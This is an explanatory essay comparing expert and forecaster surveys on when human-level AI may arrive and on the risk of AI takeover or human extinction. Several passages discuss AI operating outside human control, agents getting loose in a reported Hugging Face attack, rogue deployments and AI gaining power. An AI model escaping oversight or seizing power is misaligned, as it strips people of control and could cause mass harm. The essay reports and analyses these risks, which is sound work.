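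Some of the researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116.

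These dates are in the wrong order. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. Automating all jobs should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers' estimate for it is 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists, but differences between the questions may have contributed. People who estimated when all jobs would be automated first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think of the hardest cases. People who estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive had no such prompts and were told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not an accident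 of one sample.

An even smaller change in wording had a large effect. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 50 percent chance, their combined answer was 17 years. When they were asked for the probability by specific future years, the combined answer was 34 years. The published date of 2047 averages over both versions.

The researchers also estimated the risk of extinction, each answering one of three questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results.

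| What the researchers gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the second median is probably higher because a stated cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, as Tversky and Kahneman found with their question about an invasion of Poland. All three questions also cover futures in which people survive but no longer hold power.

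The researchers were more doubtful about conflicting goals. They estimated the chance that some advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The median researcher put only one trait, taking actions to gain power, below 50%.

### AI that can do office work

Newer forecasts put broadly human-level AI anywhere from about 2032 to 2050. The latest of these dates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The panel answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two tests:

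- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

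These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and would be later without that assumption. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). If the probability rose steadily after that, it would reach 50 percent in about 2057. The panel might also take some time to agree that AGI had arrived.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier date from a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked for the government. Their median guess was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 2038 for AI that significantly surpasses people. Twenty thought AI would never significantly surpass people. The survey's definition of human-level AI sets no limit on cost and doesn't require a system to beat the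 top tenth of professionals, which could account for part of the 18-year difference from LEAP's experts.

The forecasting website Metaculus gives a similar date. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, so it uses ones that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. This probably makes its dates earlier.

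LEAP also asked experts how important AI would be by 2040 compared with past technologies. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24 percent to agriculture, and 11 percent to the rise of humans. An AI takeover would belong in the last group, but so would some very good outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity when they call it a normal technology, so the most common expert view is closer to theirs than to Yudkowsky's.

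### Jobs that need a body

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) collected answers in February from 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes much manual work, which LEAP left out. Yet the median date was 2033, 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

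Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. One put the difference at one to three years and expected robots to be the limiting factor. That is a short delay, given how often robots still fail at simple manual tasks.

Even if these respondents are right, machines that could do 90 percent of jobs might still need people to survive, because the remaining 10 percent could include essential work. The respondents were also estimating when someone could build such machines, not when there would be enough of them.

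Forecasts about particular robots are easier to check. In mid-2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, but only 19 people had made forecasts. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 by that deadline. Neither milestone is close to self-sufficiency; a robot that can assemble a computer from standard parts, for example, still needs someone to make the chips.

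### The chance of losing control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. But only about a quarter of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

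Many practitioners therefore expect AI to escape control without expecting anything like Skynet. "Outside human control" could describe a takeover, but it could also describe agents that get loose for a week. On July 16, the day after the survey closed, Hugging Face announced an attack that fit the weaker meaning.

The AI safety leaders' median estimate was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5 to 95 percent. Some of this risk comes from people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more effort to go into preventing that. On average, the group slightly favored putting less effort into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI.

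Skilled forecasters have been far less worried about extinction. In a 2022 tournament described by Grace and colleagues, superforecasters gave a median 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 percent. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts and superforecasters thought in May and June that a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event would not have to involve AI taking power.

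The closest thing to a forecast of Skynet came in the discussion below the survey of safety leaders, where Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a 35 percent chance of an AI takeover within ten years. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, estimated that a takeover would on average kill about half of the people then alive, and would have a 25 percent chance of causing extinction within 300 years. Shlegeris mostly agreed with that estimate. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 9 percent chance that a takeover happens in the next decade and leads to extinction within 300 years. These are two people's judgements, and they cover a takeover by any route.

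### Named forecasters and their interests

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel's podcast is largely about AI, so it benefits from public interest in the subject.

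Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast later that month, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 refer to different milestones, because AI could surpass experts in every field before machines can do all physical work. In 2025 Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work. That gives Erdil a financial reason to make automation sound close, which makes the later date more credible.

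The heads of AI companies generally give the earliest dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, leaders of top AI companies were among the credible forecasters who in early 2026 expected AGI within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that superintelligence is "in sight". His company, Meta, is spending billions of dollars trying to build it. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a date that reflects the company's plans as much as its expectations.

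These executives have seen unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build. They also need to raise money for data centres and recruit researchers, and predicting early dates helps with both. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of their confidence comes from inside knowledge and how much from salesmanship. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than such warnings of imminent superintelligence.

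Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and may take over. Both work for the AI Futures Project, whose reputation is closely tied to the possibility of rapid progress. The scenario's title suggests more certainty than they have. According to a comment on the survey of safety leaders, as of January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. These ranges are compatible with almost every other date given here, so a single year would misrepresent either forecast.

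### Who answers the surveys

The safety leaders' dates and risk estimates have an obvious bias, because people who expect AGI to be distant or harmless have little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe or to attend a summit about it. One critic in the discussion thought the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and objected that the guests had received memos promoting some of the views they later endorsed. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos.

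Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found their practitioners through professional contacts and recommendations, and 111 of the 350 people they invited took part. People who already considered AI important may have been more likely to accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work.

Grace and colleagues had a much broader sample. Only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part, but the team offered payment, revealed little about the subject beforehand and found no sign of a large bias in who replied. But few of these researchers were experts on the question. Fewer than 8 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

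Deciding which group to trust therefore partly means deciding which kind of error to risk. The safety leaders have thought about the question for years, but they are a self-selected group who favor a particular answer. Most of the AI researchers did not choose their field because of their view on this question, but many were probably giving a first impression.

Wording can matter even more than the choice of group. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Even forecasting specialists make mistakes with wording. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a critic found an error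 in how it had framed one question.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Forecasters do have a record on smaller milestones, and AI has recently reached those involving mental work earlier than they predicted.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a prize of $1 million. In results Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on September 8, 2026. If the experts' 60 percent were spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance for the first year would be only about 4 percent.

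The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates. They expected about 20 years to pass between AI writing a bestselling novel and AI being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which puts the second in the 2040s at the earliest.

LEAP's forecasts for software went out of date even faster. In its spring survey, the panel forecast how long a task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By November, METR's best figure at 50 percent success was 27 hours. Even if the 80 percent figure was only a fifth of that, it was more than five hours. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, but both dates now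 look late.

Forecasts about physical work, by contrast, have tended to be too early. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers pushed back their dates for automating surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers, but brought forward their date for automating AI researchers. Musk's forecast for Optimus also failed. This evidence is limited, but it is a reason to bring forward the dates for software without doing the same for robots.

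Forecasts made with several methods now put AGI earlier than they used to. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, the same kind of model gives about 2030 with newer data. They treat the agreement between surveys, prediction markets and computing models as a sign that the shift is real. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI systems.

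Some people have long suspected that experts place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. Sarma and colleagues describe this pattern but note that it rests on limited data. The 2023 survey's date was 24 years away, as was the 2050 date that LEAP's experts gave in 2026. The national security practitioners and the safety leaders do not fit the pattern, since they expect AGI within about seven years.

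Sarma and colleagues had language models write most of their review, then checked the facts and citations themselves. They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on one date, and to decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. They say, for example, that it would count against the later dates if AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if more than half of AI research were automated. Agents had partly met the first test by early 2026. They have since come closer to the second, but only on tasks of a few hours, not whole research projects.

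### No earlier than the slowest part

The table gives the year by which each group or person thought a milestone had a 50 percent chance, unless it says otherwise.

| Milestone | Forecast | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | 2028 (superforecasters) to 2030 (experts), Forecasting Research Institute | Long work without supervision |
| AI equal to the best AI researchers | About 2028, Patel | Long work without supervision |
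| Human-level AI, by definitions that do not require physical work | 2032, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues; 2050 if it comes this century, Forecasting Research Institute | Long work without supervision |
| AI outside human control | 33 percent chance by 2036, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Escape from the company |
| Machines able to do 90 percent of jobs | 2033, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Survival without people, in part |
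| Machines able to do every task | 2047, Grace and colleagues | Survival without people, in part |
| Machines able to do every job | 2116, Grace and colleagues | Survival without people, in part |
| Self-sufficient AI | By 2036, Cotra; about 2076, Lee | Survival without people |

A system that needs all these conditions cannot arrive until the last one is met. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2036 there is an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to work unsupervised for months, a 50 percent chance that armed forces will have put AI in control of many weapons, and a 20 percent chance that AI will be self-sufficient. The chance of all three cannot be more than 20 percent, because all three cannot happen without AI becoming self-sufficient. If the three were independent, the chance would be 8 percent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). The real figure would probably lie in between, since better AI would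 make each more likely.

Likewise, the whole system cannot reach a 50 percent chance before every part has. By Lee's estimate, a Skynet that could outlast humanity therefore has less than a 10 percent chance of existing before 2046, however quickly software improves. Cotra's forecast covers only one of the conditions, so it allows a much earlier date but does not predict one.

Fast progress in software could still make the slowest part arrive sooner. Patel's and Lee's dates are hard to combine, because AI that matched the best experts in every field by 2030 would be working on the problems that Lee expects to take decades.

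The less severe outcomes require fewer capabilities, so they could happen sooner. An AI takeover that kept human workers alive could come before machines are self-sufficient. Governments will largely decide when AI gets control of weapons. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96 percent of practitioners said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56 percent supported a ban on AI that kills without human authorisation. METR judged that a small rogue deployment was already plausible in early 2026.
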